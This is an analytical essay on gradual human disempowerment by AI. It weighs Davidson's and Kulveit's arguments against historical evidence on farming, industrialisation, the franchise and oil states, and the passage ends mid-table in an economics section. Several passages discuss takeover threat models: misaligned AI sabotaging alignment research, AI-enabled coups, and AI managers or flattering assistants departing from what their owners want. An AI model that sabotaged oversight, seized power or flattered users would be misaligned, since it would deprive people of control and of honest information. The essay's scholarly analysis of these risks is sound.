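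The worked example also assumes that each side can read the other's instructions and that those instructions are the ones actually running. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that to verify a foreign AI system, one country's AI would have to inspect all of its training data and code for anything faked or hidden. The foreign country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might carry secrets home, and the country could trust that AI only after inspecting it. The negotiators that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine would forget each other's secrets after a deal, but this raises the same problem, because somebody has to check that they forget.

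### Davidson's case that a few people keep power

Davidson wrote his critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues as rough notes after spending a couple of days on it. He accepts that most people could lose their power, but he doubts that everyone would, unless the AI systems were misaligned. He considers the economy, culture and the state in turn.

When human wages disappear, income still goes to the owners of land, factories and data centres. These owners are people by default, though only a small fraction of people own much. Superhuman AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income belongs to human owners. If they earn wages, companies can quickly make more chips and run more copies until pay barely covers the cost of computing. If pay somehow stays higher, governments can tax it at more than half and give the proceeds to people.

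Suppose output is 100 and AI systems earn 40 of it. If they pay 38 to rent computers, that money goes to the computers' human owners and the systems can save at most 2. A 50 per cent tax on the remainder would reduce that to 1. But one commenter replied to Davidson that some AI systems, like some companies, will earn more than they cost to run and reinvest the surplus, and may gain lasting advantages from their size. The tax is also hard to collect, because an AI-run business that wants more chips for its own purposes can record them as investment. These objections show how AI systems could accumulate wealth, but not that they would overtake human owners who have AI working for them too.

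Davidson grants that AI will produce most of what people read and watch, but he expects people with money to decide what sells. He also expects those whom AI exploits to do visibly badly, and others to copy people who are flourishing. Jan Kulveit objects that people's preferences largely come from culture, so whoever produces the culture shapes the demand. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he says influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answers that people will own the AI that makes the culture. People already own the companies that make clickbait, so this is only a little comforting.

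Davidson is most persuasive about the state. He asks how exactly Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. They could ask truthful AI assistants where events were heading. There are few leading states and few leading companies, and governments can regulate the companies. At worst, he suggests, the leaders could shelter in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take control of whatever the delegates won. This form of strategy-stealing works only if the delegates hand everything back.

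He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, could work on the problem for years. If they were aligned well enough to make real progress, their successors would be better aligned, and if they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He admits that slight misalignment might last if the systems neither helped much nor hid anything.

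He concludes that all humans could coherently lose power after researchers solve alignment, but that this is perhaps ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The figure is a guess, with no model behind it. He also thinks people can wait to deal with gradual disempowerment, because they will understand it better once it begins. This may be true for a president or a chief executive, but workers who wait for clear evidence may no longer be able to threaten a strike.

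The concentration he expects could happen without anyone planning it, if the few who own capital let markets run. Davidson distinguishes this from an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group deliberately uses AI to take power. An army of machines that obeyed only the president could make a coup possible even in a country with no foreign enemies and no competitive economy. Davidson is more concerned about coups, because they would leave power in even fewer hands.

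### What happened to the landowners

Kulveit and colleagues used Beren Millidge's example of the landed aristocracy to question whether owning capital would protect people. Landowners controlled the political system and most of the capital, which mills, canals and railways needed in enormous amounts. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocracy was at best a minor power.

Millidge thinks the landowners lost partly because the best returns came from new kinds of capital, often in firms that started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. Landowners knew how much wheat a field would yield but not how much a factory on it would earn, so they charged rents that left most of the gain to the industrialist. An index fund does not solve this problem, because it holds existing companies and much of the growth may come from companies that don't exist yet.

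Small losses in each round of growth add up. If the original owners lose a fraction *l* of their share of total wealth per round, they keep (1 − *l*)ⁿ of it after *n* rounds. With a loss of 1 per cent a round, they have half their original share after 69 rounds and a tenth after 229. With a loss of 50 per cent, they have less than 1 per cent of it after seven. They may still grow richer as their share falls. If the economy doubles in every round, their wealth stays the same with a 50 per cent loss and nearly doubles each round with a 1 per cent loss. Millidge expects that people could live in great abundance while their share shrinks towards zero.

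The aristocrats, however, lost their share to other people. Industrialists could own factories, open bank accounts and leave money to their children. Human owners as a group can lose out in the same way only if AI systems gain property or something that works like it. Davidson sees no competitive pressure towards this, because a person can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the profits. Millidge also sees little direct economic incentive to build independent AI agents, though he thinks mistakes, malice or a slow growth in autonomy could produce them. Without such agents, the history of the aristocracy is mainly a reason to expect new owners to displace old ones. That supports Davidson's forecast of power for a few, though they may not be the people who are rich today.

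The rules about who may invest support the same conclusion. A commenter defending Kulveit's view noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The reply was that these rules exclude AI systems at least as strictly, so the winners would be the people with access.

The better argument against relying on ownership is that owners can lose control of what they own. Shareholders usually know far less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems working faster than any person in industries that their owners barely understand. An owner can receive dividends for years without deciding anything that matters. This could happen without any change in property law, but only if the managers pursue something other than the owner's wishes or the owner never says what they want.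 Davidson would call the first case misalignment.

People who own little would depend on the state, with no wages to fall back on. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but these people would be like pensioners, who may go hungry if their pensions disappear. Davidson suggests that governments tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new government decision each year. That would help, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could still confiscate the investments.

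David Duvenaud expects this dependence to change politics too. He told 80,000 Hours that people whose only income was a state payment would become something like full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more. He added that the resources that support one person might instead run millions of digital beings that seemed more deserving, and that supporting a "legacy human" could come to look irresponsible.

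People also disagree about whether a falling share is bad. In a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett noted that people do not generally regard the decline of the aristocracy as a bad thing, and argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. However, the aristocrats' descendants could take jobs, vote and use the courts. People in an economy run by AI might not be able to get jobs, and whether they could vote or use the courts would depend on who held power.

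### Whether the few are compelled too

Kulveit's main reply to Davidson is that the people nominally in charge of a large institution often serve it more than they direct it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the King has little say over the money. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI systems would be aligned to. If they serve the state as an institution, ministers may end up signing whatever the systems prepare. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist.

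Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. If so, the equivalent would be AI systems that took some countries by force and frightened the others into yielding, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson asks why ministers would not see the change coming and adjust the systems' goals. Kulveit has shown that rulers can keep formal power after losing real power, but the British example does not show that this happens without an opponent able to fight.

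Davidson expects leaders to be able to cooperate because they will deal with one another repeatedly. The contest for a prize of 100 shows what this requires. Restraint earns each rival 50 a round, while cheating earns almost 100 once and then, after the other side retaliates, 25 a round. If each round counts *w* times as much as the one before, restraint is the better choice when

50/(1 − w) ≥ 100 + 25w/(1 − w)

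which simplifies to w ≥ 2/3. Leaders who care a good deal about the future can therefore keep the peace. But the formula assumes that there *is* a next round. If cheating once could produce a singleton, the other side would never get to retaliate, and no amount of patience would make restraint safe. The possibility of ending competition for good thus makes it harder to end competition by agreement.

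Warnings may not be enough either. Governments have had clear scientific advice about climate change for decades and have still cut emissions too slowly. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of Kulveit's co-authors added that rivals who want a deal may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. The co-author also imagined leaders who accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting their AI systems take over afterwards. Leaders who took this bargain would gain strength immediately, and more patient leaders might have to follow or fall behind. Leaders could therefore lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

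Davidson built a similar case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, with hundreds of others adapting their products. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, so companies stop offering truthful ones, and eventually even the AI companies' own staff have none to consult. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. The few who still want the truth keep their money but control less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and they lose the vote on what to do with the rest. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because employees would have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves.

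Most people's prospects look much the same on either account, because people would lose the leverage that wages, strikes and military service have given them. The accounts differ on how much freedom the president, the general secretary and the chief executives would have. If Davidson is right, these leaders could be generous without falling behind their rivals, so it would matter a great deal who they were. Kulveit and colleagues' account implies that a generous ruler would keep falling behind until rivals agreed to be generous too, so replacing the ruler would change little.

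## Did farming and industry change what competition rewarded?

A generous ruler falls behind only if generosity doesn't help the state win. Dafoe thinks it did help for about two centuries, because industrial states needed healthy, educated and loyal citizens. He argues that farming and industry changed which societies came out on top, and that ordinary people did well only where they were useful to the winners. The historical evidence for the first claim is good. The second is partly right, but being useful often mattered less than being hard to replace or dangerous to ignore.

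### More food from the land, less from an hour's work

The simplest explanation for the spread of farming is that it was a better way to get food. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (Bowles, 2011) tested this by comparing how many calories foraging and farming produced per hour of work. The working hours of the first farmers, who began growing cereals about 12,000 years ago, can't be measured directly, so Bowles used archaeological evidence and records of recent foragers and of farmers who worked with hand tools and mostly had plenty of land.

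Counting all the farmer's hours is difficult. Suppose an hour in the field yields a kilogram of grain, 70 per cent of it edible, with 3,400 kilocalories in each edible kilogram. The return is 2,380 kilocalories per hour in the field. Suppose also that each kilogram takes an hour to husk and grind, and that farmers must harvest 1.25 kilograms for every kilogram they process, because they keep some for seed and lose some in storage. The return per hour of total work is then 2,380/(1 + 1.25), or about 1,058 kilocalories. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the one Bowles uses.

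Bowles also adjusts for risk and delay. A forager who has a bad day can eat with a luckier neighbour, but a drought ruins every field in a farming village. He estimates that risk is equivalent to losing 8 per cent of output for farmers who rely on two crops, and 2 per cent for foragers who use nine species. Farmers also wait months for their food. This delay matters a great deal to an impatient person choosing between farming and foraging, but much less to a group's success in raising children.

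| Comparison | Farming (kilocalories per hour) | Foraging (kilocalories per hour) | Farming as a share of foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for risk or delay | 1,041 | 1,662 | 63% |
| A forager deciding whether to farm a little | 954 | 1,628 | 59% |
| A group of farmers competing with a group of foragers | 951 | 1,628 | 58% |

These estimates are rough because Bowles had data on only a handful of foraging economies, whose returns vary widely. The probability of such a gap arising by chance is below 0.5 per cent in a test based on ranks, but a comparison of averages gives a weaker bound of 8 per cent. However, most of the known biases favour the farmers. Recent farmers have metal tools and grain improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers often live on land that farmers did not want.

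A forager might farm a little because she gives up only her least rewarding foraging, such as the long walk for poor roots. Full-time farming is harder to explain, because she would have to give up her best foraging to plant worse fields. Bowles therefore looks for an explanation in competition between groups. Farming produced more food per hectare, and people who stayed in one place could raise children more easily. Stored grain and livestock were also worth stealing, which gave farmers a reason to arm.

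Farming made competition between societies depend more on how many people a territory could feed and less on how well each of them lived. Suppose a valley can feed either 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and the farmers work 60 per cent longer for each meal. The foragers have no reason to envy the farmers, but they would be outnumbered ten to one if the two groups fought over the next valley.

Competition affected societies at different times in different places. According to *Spread of the cycles*, agriculture began independently at least six to ten times, spread to many but not all cultures, and in some cases gave way to foraging again. We would expect such reversals if farming was hard to refuse only where farming neighbours were close and numerous.

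### Shorter farmers

Skeletons are separate evidence of how the first farmers lived, because children who are hungry or often ill tend to become shorter adults. Studies since the 1980s have usually found that people became shorter when they took up farming, although *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* notes places where height stayed the same or rose slightly.

Height also depends on ancestry. Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that the height predicted by people's genes fell sharply when farming arrived. Early European farmers might therefore have been short even if they had eaten well. To account for this, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both bones and DNA. They compared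 each person's height, estimated from the bones, with the height predicted by that person's genes.

Marciniak and colleagues found that Neolithic farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than their genes predicted, relative to people who lived before farming. When the researchers also adjusted for broad differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and could plausibly have been due to chance. The study is evidence, though not conclusive, that early farmers were in worse health.

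Shortness also has more than one possible cause. Bowles suggested in New Scientist (2011) that early farmers may have been sickly because they lived close to one another and to their animals, rather than because farming was a poor way to get food. A study of the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, found smaller bodies alongside a growing population. It suggests that women may have had children at shorter intervals, putting energy into reproduction instead of growth. If so, the shorter intervals between births that helped farming spread also partly explain why farmers were smaller.

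Health slowly recovered during the farming age. Marciniak and colleagues found that people grew taller relative to the height their genes predicted through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, ending about 3.3 centimetres above the Neolithic level. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) covers 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and describes impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Armies and states grew over much of this period, so competition among farming societies did not keep pushing health down.

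### Which farming societies became states

Farming peoples also competed with one another, and over several thousand years some of them built large states. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes of this growth, and more than 100,000 combinations of them, against Seshat, a databank of past societies. Its model follows societies through time, so the researchers could check whether a change in a factor such as farming tends to come before a change in the size and organisation of the state.

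The best-supported explanation combines more productive farming with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. The databank doesn't directly record how often societies fought, so the team used the range and sophistication of each society's weapons to estimate the intensity of conflict. This is reasonable, but weapons can also reflect wealth or contact with inventive neighbours.

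The Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time* explains that Turchin and colleagues measured farming in tons of the main crop per hectare per year. A ruler who wants a large army needs a lot of food from his territory and cares less how many hours each peasant works to produce it. Bowles's first farmers and Turchin's later states both had an advantage in output per hectare, but the people doing the work would have cared more about output per hour.

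Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, dispute the idea that states arose because land was productive. They argue that states arose where people depended on cereals, because grain ripens at a known time and keeps well, so a tax collector can find it and carry it off. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until someone needs it and rots soon after harvest. Using several datasets that span thousands of years, they found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, but found no similar effect for land productivity.

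If they are right, an invention can raise output and still make most people worse off, because it also makes them easier to tax and rule. MacInnes and colleagues make a general argument of this kind in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). According to Kulveit and colleagues, the paper argues that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, and that a seemingly beneficial technology may reduce well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive. Under such conditions, "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

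Suppose two neighbouring peoples learn to grow and store more grain. In one, the farmers eat the extra food, while in the other, a king takes it to feed 5,000 soldiers. The first people live better until the soldiers arrive. Then they either pay the king or raise their own army and taxes. Either way, both peoples end up with a ruler who takes the extra grain. The cereal evidence makes this sequence plausible, but it does not show how often competition, rather than domestic ambition, produced unequal states.

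The farming age also counts against the claim that usefulness protects people. Farming states could not exist without peasants, who grew the food and often did the fighting, yet serfdom and forced labour were common. A ruler who needs people's work can pay them for it or stop them from leaving.

The Black Death tested this by making workers scarce. It killed at least a third of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but labourers could leave for a better employer, and their real wages roughly doubled over the next hundred years. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords gradually bound peasants to the land instead. Scarcity gave workers bargaining power only where landlords could not band together, with the state's backing, to stop them from moving.

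### Sixty years of British wages

Industry again changed which societies won, and a large population that farmed well was no longer enough. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, Britain, with fewer than 30 million people, defeated China, with about 400 million.

Competition also helped industrial technology spread. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad studied the past two hundred years and found that states adopt technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few of them. They also found that governments promote adoption partly because they worry about growing international competition. This supports Dafoe's account of why societies industrialise, but it does not show who benefits when they do.

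In Britain, workers waited a long time to benefit from industrialization. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* recounts their history, drawing on a 2024 article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. When machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, yarn became cheap, and many displaced spinners found work weaving it at home. Later, the power loom could make more cloth than 10 to 20 hand weavers and needed few people to tend it. Hand weavers' average pay in the cotton industry fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, not adjusted for changes in prices.

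Machinery first complemented the weavers' work and then replaced it. Within a generation, competition between mill owners went from rewarding those who could hire weavers to rewarding those who could do without them. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* admitting that it could make workers redundant.

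Factory workers were not redundant, but at first they gained little. In *Engels' Pause*, Robert Allen (2009) combined estimates of output, wages and profits for the whole British economy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

By these figures, the wage fell about 23 per cent relative to output per worker between 1780 and 1840, then made up more than half of that loss by 1900. If both start at 100 in 1780, output per worker reaches 146 and the wage 112 by 1840, and they reach about 277 and 250 by 1900. The calculation is approximate because economists use different prices to adjust output and wages. Gregory Clark, another historian of British wages, estimates faster real wage growth in the early period than Allen does.

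In Allen's explanation, which does not depend on politics, new machinery made capital scarce and profitable, so profits took a growing share of income. Owners reinvested those profits, and once there were enough machines, competition for people to run them pushed wages up. Trade unions, cheaper food and wider voting rights could also have helped raise wages in the later period, but national averages don't show how much each contributed.

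Health in the cities followed a similar course. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, and did not recover until the 1850s. Those cities were the centre of the world's most successful industrial economy. Manufacturers as a group needed healthy workers, but each could replace a sick worker with a newcomer from the countryside or Ireland.

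This qualifies Dafoe's premise. A worker's pay depends on how much the employer would lose if that worker left. In the early industrial economy, employers would have lost very little if almost any one worker left, even though they could not run their factories without workers.

### Soldiers and schools

States competed on the size of their armies as well as on output. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) compiles data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, a very large army soon ran out of food, because the horses pulling its supply wagons ate much of the load. Railways let states move and feed far more men, and armies grew. Late in the twentieth century, missiles and precision weapons made mass armies less useful, and armies shrank.

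Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage found little sign that the French Revolution was a turning point in the share of the population that states mobilised, although historians have often credited it with creating the mass army by making subjects into citizens willing to fight. On their evidence, military technology did much to determine how many citizens a great power needed as soldiers, and that need later declined.

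The effect on citizens is less certain. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), which covers twenty countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich most heavily during and after wars of mass mobilisation. In their account, people accepted that the rich should at least give their money if the poor had to give their lives. Britain's voting reform of 1918 shows a similar link, giving the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19.

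The same reform gave women the vote only if they were over 30 and met a property test. This left out most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories, though they had been as useful to the war as many of the men. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until after the revolution of 1905. Military service could strengthen a claim to rights, but rulers could still refuse to grant them.

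The shrinking of mass armies is a better test. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s, the United States in 1973 and France around the turn of the century. Nobody in those countries lost the vote as a result, and public social spending across the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rose from about 15 per cent of output in 1980 to about 20 per cent in 2019. Top tax rates fell, as the argument of *Taxing the Rich* implies they would. People therefore kept most of what they had gained even though their governments needed fewer of them as soldiers. This shows that people can safely lose one kind of usefulness, but not that they can safely lose every kind, because their governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

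Schooling, which looks like the clearest case of states investing in people for economic return, may have expanded partly for another reason. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars. She argues that they feared the poor and wanted to prevent another rebellion by teaching children to obey. On this account, the skills children learned were partly a by-product.

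### Why rulers shared the vote

Fear is also central to the best-known theory of how voting rights spread. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue that the rich gave votes to people who were likely to tax them because the alternative was revolution, and a promise of money would not have been enough to prevent it.

Suppose workers can revolt successfully only one year in five, when bread is expensive and the army is unreliable. In that year the elite will pay them 10 to stay calm. In the other four it has no reason to pay anything, so workers can expect an average of 2 a year. If a revolution would be worth 5 a year to them, they will revolt when they get the chance, even if the elite promises 10 every year, because they know it will break that promise once the danger passes. The vote solves this problem because workers can use it to raise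 taxes even in the quiet years.

Acemoglu and Robinson support the model with the history of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Earl Grey, who led Britain's reform of 1832, said he wanted to prevent the need for a revolution. According to Knowable Magazine, cavalry in Manchester had charged a crowd of about 60,000 people demanding political reform in 1819, killing up to 18. The government responded first with more repression and only later with reform. The 1832 act gave Manchester its first seats in Parliament but still left most men without a vote.

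A politician's speeches are weak evidence of why he acted, and a few national histories could fit several theories. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) therefore tested the theories statistically in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, using data on European countries from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which a government had reason to fear but could do little to cause. Unrest at home is a poor measure because a government's own reforms can calm or encourage it. Revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made voting reform considerably more likely. War also had some effect, but theories that credit economic modernisation received little support.

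A revolution in a neighbouring country can also spread ideas, and some rulers may have extended the vote because they or their supporters had come to see it as right. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that part of the British elite wanted reform even without the threat of revolution. When few people could vote, politicians could win by handing out favours to individuals, but a larger electorate meant they had to offer things everyone could use, such as the clean water and sewers that crowded cities badly needed. This theory accounts well for the growth in spending by British towns, while the threat of revolution, which Aidt and Jensen tested, accounts better for the timing of reform across Europe.

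None of these theories explains the vote as something rulers gave people to make them more productive. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, rulers gave people the vote because people could do damage, and an unemployed weaver can join a revolt as well as an employed one can. This partly supports Dafoe's critics, since losing a job to AI would not by itself take away people's power to threaten a government. But automated police and soldiers would weaken that threat, which supports Dafoe.

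### Rulers who live on oil

Oil money nearly removes a ruler's need for taxpayers, which is why Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Drago and Laine, compare an AI-funded state to an oil exporter. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), Michael Ross reviewed the hundreds of studies of the subject since 2001 and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps start violent conflicts in low- and middle-income countries.

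Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the link between natural resources and dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that most studies compare different countries, but a country may be both autocratic and dependent on oil for some older reason, such as a weak state that never developed other industries. They instead followed 168 countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and tested whether each became more autocratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests resources seemed to favour democracy.

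Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, prices rose, and the money went to the state. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after this change. Their result fits the theory well, since oil revenue, rather than oil itself, should free a ruler from depending on his citizens. But they chose the dividing date after seeing the earlier results, so the evidence is less convincing than if they had predicted the date.

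Even if Ross is right, oil mainly affects whether people can remove their rulers. Rulers of oil-rich countries differ widely in how well they look after their people. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per person while most of its people remained poor. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and schooling, and secure government jobs. Oil revenue seems to let rulers choose whether to look after their people, and the government with AI revenue and no rival could make the same choice.

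The Gulf states also seem to contradict the premise. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's residents and do almost all the work in its private sector. The economy depends on them, yet they have few political rights and for many years could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Citizens, whom the economy needs much less, are among the best-provided-for people in the world. Foreign workers are easy to replace and deport, while citizens are harder to deport, have relatives in the army and the ministries, and can endanger the ruling family if they are angry. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on its people.

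Votes don't guarantee good treatment either. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, studied Brazilian municipalities, which receive royalties when oil companies find oil nearby. Those with oil reported much higher spending on public services, but surveys and official records showed that services and household incomes improved much less than the spending implied, if at all. These local governments were elected, but the money did not come from taxes on their voters, who may not have known how much there was to spend.

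People usually answer such cases by pointing to Norway, which has a great deal of oil, little corruption and generous public services, and saves most of its oil revenue in a fund for future generations. But all adult Norwegians could vote by 1913, and companies did not find large amounts of oil until 1969. The country already had honest courts, strong unions and a working tax system when the money arrived. Its example shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that a windfall would produce them.

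Norway is also a milder test than it appears, because withdrawals from the fund have recently paid for about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxing people and businesses. Norwegian ministers therefore still have a financial reason to want educated and healthy workers. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to want them, and no democracy has yet been in that position for long.

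### People who are not useful

Pensioners are a hard case for the premise, though their votes and the hopes of younger workers may explain much of the spending on them. The history of pensions offers some evidence for both sides. Germany introduced the first national old-age pension in 1889, for people over 70. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped to draw workers away from socialism, so fear again seems to have driven the policy, though not fear of the pensioners themselves.

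If pensioners' votes were the main protection, democracies should spend more on pensions than dictatorships do. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* After allowing for income and the age of the population, they found little difference in spending on social security. Something other than elections must therefore have sustained pensions in the dictatorships. It could have been the expectations of younger workers, in which case much of the protection still came indirectly from workers' usefulness.

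People with severe disabilities are a harder case, since some of them are never able to work, but many countries pay for their care, often for life. They are too few to win elections or start revolutions. Relatives and sympathetic strangers demand the spending, which is a small share of national income. This is good evidence that affection and moral conviction can protect people who are of no use to the state, at least while those who care about them have power and the cost is low.

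That protection has also failed terribly. From 1939 the Nazi government murdered disabled people in hospitals and institutions. It described them as a burden on a nation at war and wanted their beds for other uses. The programme's first phase killed about 70,000 people. The government officially stopped it in 1941 after families and clergy protested, but the killing continued by other means. Protest could sometimes restrain even this government, but the killings show what could happen when rulers judged people by their usefulness. Ideology drove the murders more than military need did, since other countries fought the same war without such a programme.

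### What two transitions can prove about a third

Farming and industry both changed which societies won. Someone who began with no opinion about whether the next transition would do the same could apply Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from repeated trials. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the probability that the next trial succeeds at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even if the transitions were perfectly comparable, two successes in two trials would raise that probability only from 50 to 75 per cent.

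The transitions to farming and industry aren't perfectly comparable. They also aren't independent, because industry arose in societies that farming had built. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* concedes that with so few cases, a person's views about what is different this time could easily outweigh the historical average. It also raises the possibility that the right comparison is the arrival of a more intelligent species, in which case we could learn little from the history of farming and industry. Calling AI a third transition already assumes much of what the comparison is supposed to establish.

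We can learn more about mechanisms from the record, because each transition contains many smaller cases. Hand weavers, conscripts, Gulf citizens and English labourers after the plague were often treated better or worse according to how much others stood to lose by treating them badly. Treatment followed usefulness much less closely. Peasants, early factory workers and migrants in Qatar were all useful, yet were often treated badly. The evidence best supports a modified premise, that people do well when others cannot easily replace, coerce or ignore them.

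This version weakens the optimists' case in one way, because a person could keep a useful job beside an AI system and still lose most of her bargaining power if the system let her employer replace her within a day. But it also supports their case, because votes, property, family ties and the ability to disrupt also give people bargaining power, and these can outlast a particular job.

No large society has seen all these sources of leverage weaken together, so we can't tell from history what would happen. Past cases can show that losing some leverage tends to hurt people, but the harm from losing nearly all of it might be proportionate, much worse, or milder because rich societies can easily afford to be generous.

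Some findings would still weaken the premise considerably, such as evidence that rulers in several countries extended rights and services to groups with no economic or military value and no realistic means of revolt, and kept doing so for generations while facing dangerous rivals. The care of disabled people partly fits this description, but the groups are small and the cost is modest, so a large group would be much stronger evidence.

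The comparison between AI revenue and oil revenue would be much weaker if researchers found that the timing of large oil discoveries had no effect on how governments treated their citizens, even where the state received the money and had weak institutions beforehand. Haber and Menaldo's results point toward this conclusion, while Andersen and Ross's point against it.

British evidence could also weaken Dafoe's argument, which depends on the gains after 1840 having come largely from workers' growing value to employers and the state. Historians could compare similar industrial towns. If wages, sanitation and schooling improved only where unions, churches or reformers were strong, however scarce labour was, it would seem more likely that people won these gains by organising. They might then be able to win them again even if their labour were no longer needed. National averages such as Allen's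 cannot distinguish the two explanations, because labour became both more valuable and better organised across Britain during the same decades.

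## Will AI replace people or still need them?

The more AI replaces people's work, the more of this they would have to win again. If AI mainly complements human work, states and firms will still gain from having skilled and healthy people, and competition will reward much the same things as before, as defenders of the normal technology thesis expect. If AI mainly substitutes for human work, Dafoe's condition holds, and a competitor that neglected its people could win.

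*Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) contrasts two groups. One sees AI as the latest wave in a long process of automation, which will destroy some jobs and create others, and thinks there is "nothing special" about it in the long run. The other expects artificial general intelligence to make human labour redundant and thinks "this would change everything".

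People who expect AI to replace workers and people who expect it to still need them can be describing the same software. A program that drafts contracts lets a senior lawyer take on more clients and leaves her juniors with less work. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warns in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that the distinction between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but "trickier in practice".

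### Hammers and hands

Growing stocks of machinery have usually raised wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) explains why with the example of hammers. A person with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As hammers become plentiful, each extra one adds less, and the hands that can swing them become more valuable. This effect would disappear if machines could do the work without people.

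Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase their machines per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. A standard formula for output, with equal weights on labour L and machines M, is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If employers pay workers what an extra hour of work adds to output, the wage is the derivative of Y with respect to L, which is ½L^(ρ−1)·Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying by L and dividing by Y gives labour's share of income:

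L^ρ / (L^ρ + M^ρ)

Suppose labour stays at 1 while machines increase from 1 to 100. At the start, labour's share is 50 per cent and the wage is 0.5, whatever the elasticity. If σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and labour's share falls to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the share rises to 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 machines | Labour's share | Wage | Output lost if half the workers stop |
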